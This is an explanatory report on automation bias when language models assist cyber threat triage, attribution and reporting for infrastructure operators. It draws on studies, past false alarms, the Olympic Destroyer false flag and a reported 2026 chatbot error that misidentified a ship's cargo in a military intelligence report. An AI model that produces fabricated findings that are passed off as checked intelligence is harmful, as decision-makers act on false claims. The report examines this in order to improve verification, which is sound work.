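# Automation bias and overreliance when generative AI assesses cyber threats and attacks on critical infrastructure

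## What are automation bias and cyber threat assessment?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output without checking it enough, and to discount evidence against it. Psychologists named it in the 1990s while studying what pilots do when a usually reliable cockpit computer is wrong.

A cyber threat assessment is a judgment of whether an attack on computer systems is happening or likely, how serious it is and who is behind it. Security teams, intelligence services and the operators of power grids and waterworks make these judgments every day, often in a hurry and from incomplete evidence. Since about 2023, some of them have used large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can sort alerts, summarise reports on attackers and suggest who is responsible. A team that relies too heavily on LLMs may shut down a healthy pumping station or leave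 an intruder inside it, but a team that refuses to use them may never get to an important alert.

### The terms

Overreliance means relying on a system more than its accuracy on the task warrants. An analyst may be right to trust a model's translation of a Russian forum post, yet overrely on the same model by trusting its guess about who wrote the post. Complacency means watching a system less closely because it usually works. Automation bias occurs in the decision itself, when the operator accepts the system's answer and disregards evidence against it.

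Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias: rejecting advice because it comes from a machine, even when the advice is sound. An analyst shows it when she dismisses a detector's warning that she would have accepted from a person. The term doesn't fit well if she ignores the detector after forty false alarms in a week, because she then has a reason to distrust it.

Automation bias causes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone acts on wrong automated advice. For example, an AI assistant labels a nightly backup job as ransomware, and the analyst disconnects the server from the network. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it, such as when the assistant's summary of the night's alerts omits a strange login to a control-room computer, so nobody investigates it. Errors of commission can lead to missed attacks as well as false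 alarms, because an analyst may close a case when the assistant wrongly labels an intrusion harmless.

Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance". They argue that it suggests the user is at fault, so managers turn to training or new procedures, which address only some of the causes. This objection is fair, so this report uses the word to mean a mismatch between reliance and accuracy, whatever caused it.

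### From cockpits and paper mills

In 1997, the human-factors researchers Parasuraman and Riley sorted how people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse meant overreliance. Disuse meant neglecting automation, commonly because of false alarms, which often arise because designers set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. Abuse meant automating a job without regard for what remains for the operator to do, which can encourage both misuse and disuse.

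*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each failure. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the equipment's potential benefits.

In a classic experiment, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives detailed counts for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight short simulated flights, steering with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses.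 Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges could not.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though gauges they knew to be accurate showed otherwise, and only one student followed none. They did this despite estimating the aid's reliability at about 82 per cent, below the true figure of 94, which suggests that a notice reading "AI can make mistakes" may not change much by itself.

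According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, participants without automation outperformed those with it. That was clearly true for the events that the aid missed. The overall totals, which get less attention, favored the aided group in Skitka's report, which averaged 88.67 correct responses over all 100 events, against 83.68 for the unaided group. So the aid reduced errors overall but concentrated them where it failed. That trade-off may be good in a cockpit, where instrument failures aren't deliberate, but it is worse in security, because attackers look for the events that a detector misses.

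Experience seems to offer limited protection against automation bias. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) summarises a 2010 research review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which concluded that complacency and automation bias affect novices and experts alike, and that training alone does not prevent the resulting errors. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), the review attributes both tendencies to how people divide their limited attention. An operator with several things to watch gives less attention to the one that a machine seems to have covered.

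The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also describes automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked suggested annotations labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. The size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions, so a percentage measured in one setting cannot be assumed to hold in another. Bengio and colleagues list possible remedies, including greater accountability and "reliance drills" that test whether staff rely on a system too much, but they say the usefulness of these methods depends heavily on context. They also note that researchers rarely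 get to see how people use these systems in real work.

### One alert, from sensor to decision

Suppose an engineer's laptop at a regional water company runs a scrambled command at 2:40 a.m. and then contacts a foreign server for the first time. Monitoring software on the laptop records both events, and a central logging system matches them against a rule and raises an alert. This is detection, and conventional rules and older machine learning can do it without a language model. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) places LLMs later, after software has filtered and ranked the alerts and grouped related ones, when the remaining bottleneck is human attention.

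The alert goes to the company's security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors its systems and investigates alerts. A first-line analyst triages it, deciding quickly whether to close it or pass it on. She can paste the scrambled command into a language model and ask what it does. Some products also recommend a verdict and a response.

If she passes it on, an investigation begins. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) describes analysts checking for related signals, gathering records that give context and weighing the evidence of a compromise before deciding whether to escalate. They might check, for example, whether the same account logged in elsewhere or whether anything crossed from the office network to the plant. Analysts can give some of this work to an agentic assistant, a language model that can carry out steps with software tools. In *It is Not Yet Another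 Tool* (2026), researchers built one and watched analysts use it in a working SOC.

Next the team turns to cyber threat intelligence (CTI), which is information collected and analysed about attackers, their methods and their targets. An analyst compares the foreign server and the malicious code with published reports on known groups, and a model can condense a long report into a paragraph. Someone may then attempt attribution, which means judging who carried out the attack. The clues include reused code, rented servers, working hours and choice of victim. An attacker can borrow or fake all of them, and many SOCs leave attribution to specialist firms or government agencies.

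Finally, somebody writes a page for the operations director, who will not read the logs. A model may well draft that page too. A single sentence in it can then depend on how models interpreted the command, summarized a threat report and chose the words. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* raises the same concern about AI agents in business processes generally, that a mistaken judgment can become embedded in later steps.

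### Why a water plant is not an office

The director must decide whether to isolate the plant's operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical processes such as pumps, turbines and valves. In an office, the security team can disconnect and wipe a laptop as a precaution, and usually someone loses only a morning's work. Disconnecting or restarting a controller can interrupt the water supply or damage equipment, so plant operators put safety and continuity first and want better evidence before they act. Waiting is also risky, because an intruder who reaches the controllers can cause physical harm.

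The evidence is often poorer as well, partly because logging is sparse. Controllers stay in service for decades, and operators postpone software updates that would require a shutdown. Many older industrial protocols do not check who sent a command, so an attacker's instruction to open a valve can look exactly like an operator's. Whether opening that valve is dangerous depends on pressure, flow and what the maintenance crew is doing that night. A language model given only the network logs lacks this information, which the plant engineer has.

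### Likelihood and confidence

A careful report to the director would separate likelihood, which is how probable a claim is, from confidence, which is how good the evidence and reasoning behind that estimate are. Someone who has inspected a fair coin can have high confidence that the chance of heads is one in two. In the water company's case, an analyst might write that a particular criminal group was likely responsible, then say in a separate sentence that her confidence is low because the judgment rests on one piece of code that other groups could have copied. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, the standard for analytic writing in the US intelligence agencies, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, and analysts may not combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

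Separating likelihood from confidence matters because the two call for different actions. Low confidence is a reason to collect more evidence. When likelihood is middling but confidence is high, more evidence may not come, and the director has to choose anyway. The separation also allows a later test of calibration, the match between the stated probability and how often such judgments prove right. Across many judgments that an analyst puts at 70 per cent, about seven in ten should be true. A model's summary that reads "this activity is highly consistent with" a named group gives the director neither a probability nor an account of the evidence.

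### What analysts ask a language model

Singh and colleagues provide the best record of use inside a SOC. They analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 over ten months, from May 2023 to March 2024. The analysts worked for eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' systems around the clock. The paper treats them as one SOC, but a news release from CSIRO (2025), the Australian science agency behind the analysis, mentions centres in Ireland and Canada. All 45 analysts volunteered, and they used the model through a browser page. The model had no access to the internet or to eSentire's internal systems, and company policy barred analysts from entering confidential data.

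Three researchers classified the queries by task. Understanding, analysing or writing computer commands made up 31 per cent, typically in the form "what does this do". Writing and editing text made up 22 per cent, and work on code, scripts and search patterns 11 per cent. One-off questions accounted for 41 per cent of interactions, and three-quarters of the longer conversations had only two or three queries. Daily volume rose from fewer than ten queries in the first months to more than 30 in early 2024. A few people accounted for much of this volume, including one analyst who sent about 600 queries, but the two most common tasks stayed the same when the researchers left out the heaviest users.

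Only about 4 per cent of the queries asked for a verdict, such as "is it malicious". Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts used the model to interpret evidence and kept the decision for themselves. This fits what practitioners report elsewhere. For example, most of those interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) valued models for repetitive work but rejected them for core security decisions.

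But the 4 per cent counts only what analysts typed, and reliance happens after they read the answer. When someone asked what a command did, GPT-4 often went on to infer its intent, point out suspicious behaviour and recommend next steps, so the analyst got something close to a verdict without asking for one. The researchers acknowledge that they did not systematically code the answers and had no data on whether the answers were right, how quickly analysts worked or whether investigations reached the correct result. The logs therefore show that analysts seldom asked the model to decide, but not how often its answers determined what they decided.

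The set-up is also dated. The model had no access to the company's systems or confidential data, so it was badly placed to judge whether an alert was real, which may be one reason so few analysts asked it to. Newer assistants can query the logs themselves. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* that vendors increasingly market autonomous AI for SOCs, though evidence on real use remains limited.

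### What a language model adds to older automation

The aid in the flight simulator either announced an event or did not. A conventional intrusion detector similarly produces only an alert, a score and perhaps the name of a rule. A language model produces a paragraph that could have come from a colleague, and the prose can be just as fluent when the content is wrong. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* argues that fluent explanations make the model's advice more credible.

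The model will also explain its answers whenever the analyst asks, but explanations don't always help people catch mistakes. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more willing to accept an AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) points to other research in which explanations reduced overreliance, provided that checking the answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. An analyst can often check a model's account of a scrambled command within minutes by decoding the command herself. Checking an explanation of why a foreign intelligence service was probably behind the attack takes far longer, so explanations are most likely to mislead her about attribution, where a mistake could do the most harm.

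Errors are harder to count in a language model's output than in a detector's because the model has no fixed set of outputs. With a detector, a team can run known cases, count the false alarms and missed attacks, and adjust the threshold. Singh and colleagues chose not to code GPT-4's answers, partly because identical prompts can produce different responses and there is often no objective standard for how useful a response was. A summary can also be accurate in every sentence but leave out an important login, and an analyst who reads only the summary has no way to notice the omission. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* cites a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in which fully automatic summaries often omitted critical details or introduced factual errors, while summaries that people and models wrote together could save effort and read better.

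Finally, analysts use the same model at almost every stage of their work. Older tools did one job each, and a team learned from experience how far to trust each one. An analyst who has used a chatbot for months to tidy her reports and explain commands has learned a good deal about how well it does those tasks but very little about whether it can tell one group of attackers from another.

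## How did alarms and attributions go wrong before language models?

Analysts raised false alarms and suspected the wrong attackers long before language models. Three alarms at American utilities, in 2011, 2016 and 2021, proved false or came into doubt when investigated, and in 2018 an attacker planted evidence to mislead investigators. People remember these cases because something went wrong, so they can't show how often threat assessments fail. They are still useful for seeing where mistakes enter the process and which checks would have caught them.

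### Illinois, 2011: a login from Russia

In November 2011, the Curran-Gardner Public Water District, outside Springfield, Illinois, was investigating why a water pump had burned out. A computer repairman found in the control system's logs that someone had connected from a Russian internet address in June. *Comedy of Errors Led to False 'Water-Pump Hack' Report* (Zetter, 2011) describes how the district, out of what one trustee called an abundance of caution, reported this to the Environmental Protection Agency, which oversees rural water systems. The information then reached the Illinois Statewide Terrorism and Intelligence Center, a "fusion centre" where state police and federal agencies pool intelligence. On 10 November, two days after the repairman looked at the logs, the centre issued a report titled "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion", claiming that an intruder in Russia had turned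 the control system on and off until the pump failed.

The supposed intruder was Jim Mimlitz, whose company had helped to set up the control system. He had been on a family holiday in Russia when someone from the district phoned him and asked him to look at some data charts, so he logged in from there. His username appeared in the log beside the Russian address, and whoever wrote the report assumed that a hacker had stolen his password. Nobody from the fusion centre contacted Mimlitz, who told Zetter that he could have cleared up the matter with just one phone call.

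Operators had noticed "glitches" in the remote access system for two or three months before the pump failed. Once the writers believed there had been an intruder, they suggested in the report that the glitches were linked to the intrusion. Mimlitz attributed them to the computer's age and to another contractor's botched changes to the network.

The Department of Homeland Security's response team for industrial control systems, ICS-CERT, learned of the report on 16 November. It asked for the evidence, received a log file and found nothing in it to support the claim. Investigators then interviewed staff at the plant, inspected the equipment and collected more logs. ICS-CERT's *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011), dated 23 November, states that the team and the FBI found no evidence of an intrusion or stolen credentials, and no malicious traffic from Russia. The bulletin did not identify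 the cause of the pump's failure. Mimlitz said the logs pointed to an ordinary electrical or mechanical fault.

The agencies could not agree on who had written the report. The Illinois State Police said that Homeland Security and other agencies had compiled it. Homeland Security replied that Illinois had produced it, and that a report of its own would have needed approval from six offices. The fusion centre's internal review focused on how the report had leaked.

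### Vermont, 2016: a match on a laptop

On 29 December 2016, the FBI and Homeland Security published a report on Grizzly Steppe, their name for a Russian hacking campaign. The report came with "indicators of compromise", traces such as pieces of code and internet addresses that other organisations can search for on their own computers. According to the Kleinman Center's *The Utility Cyber Attack that Wasn’t, for Now*, officials shared such indicators with executives in 16 sectors. Burlington Electric, a municipal utility in Vermont, scanned its machines and got a match on one laptop. It isolated the laptop and told federal officials.

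The next day the Washington Post, citing unnamed US officials, reported in a headline that Russian hackers had penetrated the American electricity grid through a Vermont utility. Seven Days' *Burlington Electric Discovers Russia-Linked Malware on Laptop* (2016) reported that the utility confirmed the find late that night but said the laptop was not connected to its grid systems. The Post withdrew the claim about the grid in an editor's note a day after publication. Seven Days (2017) noted that a follow-up story on the Monday also cast doubt on the Russian connection.

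Later reporting described a much smaller event. An employee had apparently set off the alert when he checked his Yahoo email and his computer connected to a suspicious address, according to the South China Morning Post's *Malware found on US energy company laptop may not be result of Russian hack*. Investigators found malware on the laptop, but it was Neutrino, a common program that criminals spread through online advertising, and was probably unrelated to Grizzly Steppe. Fortune (2017) could not tell whether the officials had passed on wrong information, the reporters had made wrong assumptions, or both.

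In both Illinois and Vermont, people treated an indicator as proof of identity. Staff at Burlington Electric had observed only a match with a list of indicators. The headline depended on the assumptions that only the Russian campaign would produce such a match, that the laptop gave access to the grid and that the hackers had got that far. Attackers have used the addresses on such a list, but other people may use them too, and attackers often work through servers that belong to someone else.

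Searching more computers makes innocent matches more likely. Suppose companies check a million computers against a new list, and one computer in ten thousand has contacted a listed address for a harmless reason. The search will produce a hundred matches even if the attackers have touched none of those computers. Each match is worth investigating, as Burlington Electric's was, but a match alone is weak evidence of a Russian operation.

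### Florida, 2021: the dispute over Oldsmar

The alarm at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, began with an operator's account of what he saw on 5 February 2021. According to the first reports, the cursor on his screen moved by itself and raised the setting for sodium hydroxide, or lye, from about 100 parts per million to 11,100. Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023) recounts that he immediately lowered it again.

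Three days later, at a news conference, the county sheriff, Bob Gualtieri, announced an unlawful intrusion. He considered it clearly the act of someone trying to harm others, but did not know whether the intruder was in the United States or abroad (Connecticut Public, 2021). He and city officials said the public had never been at risk, because the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers and alarms would have detected the change in acidity. Snopes' *Was a Florida Water Treatment Plant Hacked?* (2021) cautioned the next day, citing Wired, that the claims still lacked first-hand corroboration.

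In March 2023 Al Braithwaite, who had been Oldsmar's city manager and had spoken at the news conference, told a panel of public administrators that the incident was a "non-event" caused by user error. According to WUSF (2023), he blamed the employee whom people had called a hero for catching it. The FBI then said it had not been able to confirm that a targeted intrusion had started the incident. The sheriff's office said its own case was still open.

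Some coverage then went too far in denying an attack. The headline of Bay News 9's *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (2023) accurately reports Braithwaite's position, but the FBI said only that it could not confirm a targeted intrusion. That could be because the operator made a mistake, because someone got into the system without choosing Oldsmar as a target, or because an attacker left no usable trace. The bureau's spokeswoman did not answer questions about when the investigation ended, whether the FBI had shared the results with the city or why it had not published them. CyberScoop found that after two years there was still little evidence of what had happened inside the plant or how a hacker could have got in.

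So the cause remains in dispute, and user error is one former official's account rather than a published finding. The sheriff's claim about intent is easier to judge, because he attributed a motive to an unidentified person three days after the event, when it was not yet certain that anyone had been involved. The obvious check was whether the plant's records showed a remote connection at the moment the operator saw the cursor move.

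### How one report comes to look like several

The fusion centre sent its Illinois report to a mailing list of emergency managers and others. It reached Joe Weiss, a consultant on industrial control systems, who wrote a blog post about it and gave details to reporters. Dozens of news stories followed, many of them describing the incident as the first time a hacker had destroyed American infrastructure. The report, the blog post and the news stories all relied on one repairman's reading of one log, so someone who read several of them might have wrongly thought that independent sources agreed.

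The Burlington story spread in a similar way. Rappler, a news site in the Philippines, ran the headline *Russia hackers penetrate US electricity grid* and repeated the Washington Post's claims, including the speculation that the Russians might have been testing whether they could get into the grid. The same article quoted the utility's statement that the laptop was not connected to grid systems, which contradicted the headline.

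Counting reports is therefore a poor way to check a claim. An analyst needs to trace each report back to whoever saw the original evidence, and if they all lead to the same person, she has only one source. Weiss himself told Zetter he was shocked that the centre had released a report without first corroborating its information, and asked why the report had not at least been labelled preliminary.

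In Illinois and Vermont, a call to the right person before publication would have stopped the story or shrunk it. In Illinois, Mimlitz's name was in the log. The early coverage of the Vermont case did not name the utility, but Greentech Media observed that the state had only two major ones, so a reporter could have called both. Burlington Electric would presumably have said, as it did that night, that the laptop was not on the grid. In Oldsmar, the alarm came from the plant itself, so anyone who called would have heard the story confirmed. A check of the computers' records was needed there, but everyone relied on what one operator remembered seeing.

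The people closest to the equipment in Illinois and Vermont acted reasonably. The water district reported something odd, and Burlington Electric disconnected a laptop, with little disruption. False alarms do harm, but so does requiring staff to be certain before they tell anyone. The errors began when other people repeated tentative observations as findings.

### Olympic Destroyer, 2018: a forged fingerprint

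The mistakes at the utilities seem to have been honest, but in February 2018 someone set out to mislead investigators. Malware that researchers named Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening ceremony of the Winter Games in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It also struck the IT provider Atos, two resort hotels, and a company that makes software for ski resorts, according to Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game*.

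CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, from a NATO-accredited research centre on cyber defence, recounts that within days, research teams looking for the culprit had found features that earlier investigations had associated with groups in China, Russia and North Korea. The most striking clue pointed to Lazarus, a hacking group that researchers link to North Korea. The security company Kaspersky discovered that the malware's wiper, the component that destroys files, contained exactly the same "Rich header" as earlier samples from Bluenoroff, a branch of Lazarus. A Rich header is a small block of data that Microsoft's programming tools write into the programs they build, recording which versions of the tools the programmer used. It can hint at who built a program, and few attackers would think to change it.

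The two wipers also had similar code for overwriting files with zeroes in blocks of 4,096 bytes. Kaspersky regarded this as weak evidence of a connection, since the older code then renamed and deleted each file and the newer code did not. The matching header looked like much stronger evidence.

Kaspersky's staff were also investigating on site at one of the victims in South Korea. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* explains that the apparent motive and some of the methods did not fit Lazarus, so the researchers went back to the header and checked each of its features by hand. They found that the header did not match the program it was attached to. Someone had copied it from a Bluenoroff file to make the wiper look like Lazarus's work. This is a false flag, which is evidence planted to blame someone else.

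An illustrative calculation shows why the trick could work. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 per cent probability that Lazarus built the wiper, and assumes that any Lazarus wiper would carry the header. If one in a thousand wipers from other groups would carry it by coincidence, finding the header raises the probability of Lazarus to 99.6 per cent. But if one in ten other attackers would plant it deliberately, finding it raises the probability only to about 71 per cent. A perfect match is strong evidence only when copying is hard, because a forgery can also match perfectly.

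In *Who Wasn't Responsible for Olympic Destroyer*, Rascagneres and Lee of Cisco Talos, another security company, declined to name anyone. They judged the evidence contradictory and argued that the software could not settle the question without help from traditional intelligence sources. They pointed out that similar code need not mean the same author, since two groups can take code from the same place. They also warned that a mistaken attribution can do lasting harm, because a government can cite it later when denying a well-founded accusation.

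The security company ESET now attributes Olympic Destroyer to Sandworm, a group that analysts commonly identify with Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. In October 2020 the US Department of Justice indicted six Russians on charges of carrying out various Sandworm attacks. An indictment is an allegation, but it typically rests on much more than a comparison of files.

In September 2018, seven months after the Olympics attack, the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published *A Guide to Cyber Attribution*. It divides the evidence into tradecraft (how an attacker usually behaves), infrastructure, malware, intent, and information from outside sources such as security companies. The guide gives most weight to tradecraft, because habits are harder to change than tools. But it warns that tradecraft loses value as evidence once it becomes public, because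 others can imitate it. Analysts can also use a method called analysis of competing hypotheses, in which they test each clue against every plausible suspect instead of looking only for clues that fit the leading suspect.

### Poland, 2025: different evidence, different culprits

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, a real attack hit at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a combined heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers. The attackers damaged controllers at the farms and cut off communication with the grid operators, but the farms kept generating electricity. At the heat and power plant, security software blocked the attackers' data-destroying malware.

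*Energy Sector Incident Report*, by Poland's national cyber emergency team, CERT Polska, concludes that one attacker was behind all of this, but investigators disagreed about which one. ESET, whose software had blocked the wiper, published its own analysis, as did the industrial security company Dragos in *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*.

| Investigator | Group named | Main evidence | Stated confidence |
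|---|---|---|---|
| CERT Polska | Static Tundra, also called Berserk Bear or Dragonfly | The attackers' servers and hijacked routers overlap with the group's known infrastructure | No level given; could not determine whether Sandworm took part |
| ESET | Sandworm | The wiper and the way it spread resemble earlier Sandworm attacks, and the target suits the group | Medium, and only for the wiping |
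| Dragos | ELECTRUM | Its own work responding to the incident | Moderate |

The three names in the table probably refer to only two groups. Dragos' *ELECTRUM* attributes the 2015 and 2016 attacks on Ukraine's power grid to the group ELECTRUM, and ESET attributes the same attacks to Sandworm. The disagreement is therefore between Sandworm, which belongs to Russian military intelligence, and Static Tundra, which the FBI links to Center 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service, according to SecurityWeek.

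ESET's case depends mainly on a comparison with ZOV, a wiper it had found at a Ukrainian financial institution in November 2025 and attributed to Sandworm with high confidence. Both wipers skip certain folders and treat small files differently from large ones. Both sets of attackers used Group Policy, the Windows feature that lets administrators manage every computer in an organisation, to set off the destruction. ESET also said it knew of no other recently active group that had used wipers against targets in the European Union. As evidence against the attribution, it noted that Sandworm had usually operated covertly in Poland, by spying or by disguising destruction as ransomware.

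CERT Polska also examined the wiper from the Polish attack and agreed with ESET on much of the evidence, but drew a more cautious conclusion. It saw some resemblance to Sandworm's tools but considered it too slight for an attribution. The script that spread the wiper used a technique familiar from Sandworm attacks but shared no code with Sandworm's earlier scripts, and ESET also found no strong similarity in the code.

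Both could be partly right. ESET could not see how the attackers first got in, and it raised the possibility that another group had broken in first. In 2025, it had seen a group called UAC-0099 break into Ukrainian targets and then hand them over to Sandworm. But a simple handover does not fit CERT Polska's findings very well, because the team linked Static Tundra's infrastructure to both the first break-in and later stages, including the connections the attackers used to deploy the wiper. Naming Static Tundra is also awkward, because this would be the first destructive attack publicly attributed to the group. The evidence that some Russian state group was responsible looks considerably better than the evidence for either Sandworm or Static Tundra specifically.

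The wording of these judgments can also make them seem more certain than they are. ESET (2026) opened its first announcement by stating that the attack was the work of Sandworm, and gave its confidence as medium only in the next paragraph, so a reader who stopped after the opening would have missed it. Its later technical post limited the attribution to the wiping.

According to SecurityWeek, CERT Polska has the authority only to describe how the attackers worked and point to a likely "threat actor". At the time, Poland's secret services had not publicly named a culprit.

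CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), published in August, revealed an attack on a second, smaller heat and power plant, which serves 50,000 residents. The attackers shut down a steam turbine there, but the operators responded quickly and nobody lost heating. The investigation took more than three months and found that the attackers had entered through a private mobile network, a route that CERT Polska believes nobody had seen in a real attack before. The announcement of the follow-up does not name an attacker, but the new findings show that the January attributions were published before the public had a full account of the campaign.

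### Will AI make imitation easier?

CERT Polska concluded that a language model had probably written most of LazyWiper, the script that destroyed files at the manufacturing company. The script had no distinctive features, so the team could not use it for attribution.

Some people in the industry expect AI to help attackers fake evidence as well. In IT Brew's *AI is complicating cyber attribution*, Joe Saunders, the chief executive of RunSafe Security, argues that a sophisticated false flag used to require considerable expertise and resources, and that AI can help attackers imitate another group's style, language and choice of infrastructure. Tim Chang of Thales replies that AI also helps defenders examine traffic and find patterns. Both men work for companies that sell security products, and neither cites a case in which AI produced a successful false flag.

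LazyWiper supports a more limited worry, that an attacker who lets a model write his code may leave fewer traces of his own habits. That makes him harder to identify but does not put the blame on anyone else. A convincing false flag takes more work. Copying the header into Olympic Destroyer was probably easy, but the forgery failed because the rest of the program did not match it. If a model can help an attacker make all the details agree, checking a file for inconsistencies will expose fewer forgeries. Investigators would depend more on evidence outside the file, such as the doubts about motive and method that led Kaspersky's researchers to re-examine the header.

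## Which false assessments have been traced to generative AI?

The two best-known false threat assessments blamed on a chatbot concerned a Chinese ship and the supporters of a football club, and neither was about a cyber attack. In cyber security, the fullest record comes from the maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data, who have publicly documented made-up security reports generated by language models. There appears to be no public case in which a language model led investigators to blame the wrong attacker for an attack on infrastructure.

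### A Chinese ship in the Middle East

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an episode from spring 2026, when the United States was at war with Iran. An intelligence report that spread widely through the American armed forces claimed that components of a nuclear weapons programme were aboard a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The military made plans to intercept the ship.

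CNN's sources said the mistake began with an analyst at Special Operations Command. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst gave a chatbot information about the ship's cargo manifest. The underlying intelligence came from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii. The chatbot used both public information and classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications), and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into an intelligence report and sent it out.

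That second use may have mattered as much as the first. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, it put the finding into the standard format that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. An official layout makes a claim look as if somebody has already checked it, which a chat window does not. Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and methods. A report that did so would have disclosed that a chatbot had identified the cargo. Officials seem to have learned this only when they looked into the report just before the operation.

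According to The Indian Express, more experienced analysts caught the mistake by checking the underlying information. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that this check was difficult. People could have done it before the report went out, just as someone could have phoned the contractor in Illinois.

### What four unnamed sources can establish

CNN's four sources are all anonymous and did not all make the same claims, as shown by a long extract from the CNN article reprinted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). All four described the plans to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it. One of those two and one other source said military planes were already in the air. Only one source called the report "entirely false", and the same source said it "almost started a war".

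Other outlets omitted some of these distinctions. Ynetnews attributed the boarding party and the aircraft to all four sources. The Indian Express attributed the two remarks to two different people, as did TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*, whose headline also described components of a weapons programme as nuclear arms. All of these articles were based on one CNN investigation, but some made its evidence look a little stronger.

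CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying, so outsiders can't check how wrong the report was. CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government system, but that may make little difference. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* reports that a former senior US official told CNN the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones.

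Press accounts differ on how the chatbot got the classified material. The Indian Express reports that the analyst supplied it, while Ynetnews describes a system that combined public information with intelligence held in government databases. This matters because an analyst who pastes in the evidence can compare the answer with it, but may never see the passage the system misread if the system finds the evidence itself. According to TechRadar, nobody has disclosed which checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation.

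The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's requests for comment. US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, did not immediately reply either, according to NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China*. A Defense Department official later told The Daily Beast, without confirming or denying the story, that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and remains committed to verifying intelligence rigorously.

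Within days, IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reported that three Democratic senators with senior roles in overseeing intelligence and defence had asked for an investigation. Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons wanted inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to have unrestricted access. Their letter cites "a public report" and refers to a "potential" AI hallucination, meaning a false statement that a model produces as if it were fact. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that nothing the senators released independently establishes what happened.

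The core of the story is probably true. Four people described the interception plans to two reporters, and the Pentagon did not deny the story when given the chance. How close the troops came to boarding is less certain. The claim about nearly starting a war is one person's opinion of what might have followed.

It is also unclear whether the mistake required a chatbot. In 1993, the United States accused a Chinese freighter, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none on board. AI may have made the 2026 mistake happen faster. One source told CNN that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster," and some intelligence officials said its rapid adoption puts analysts under pressure to produce and share reports more quickly.

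How often this happens is also unknown. One of CNN's sources said that similar hallucinations had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community, but CNN published no count. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million defence personnel used the department's GenAI.mil service within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. If one prompt in a million led to a serious false report, there would already be dozens of such reports. One exposed near miss is consistent with that rate or a far lower one.

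The ship case is worrying for security teams because a model's guess reached an official page that other people act on. The director of a water company reads such pages too, and is no better placed than a naval commander to see where a sentence came from. Mistakes in cyber assessments are also harder to discover, because nobody can verify an attribution by physical inspection, as a boarding party can by opening a container. An armed operation also involves many people who have reason to ask for the evidence again, whereas an analyst who closes an alert on a model's advice may be the last person to look at it.

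### The school strike, and blaming AI too quickly

People can also blame AI for mistakes it did not make. In late February 2026, an American missile hit an elementary school in Iran and killed more than 150 people. Critics soon suspected AI, partly because of earlier reports that the US military had used Anthropic's model Claude in capturing Venezuela's president. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed the strike on human error.

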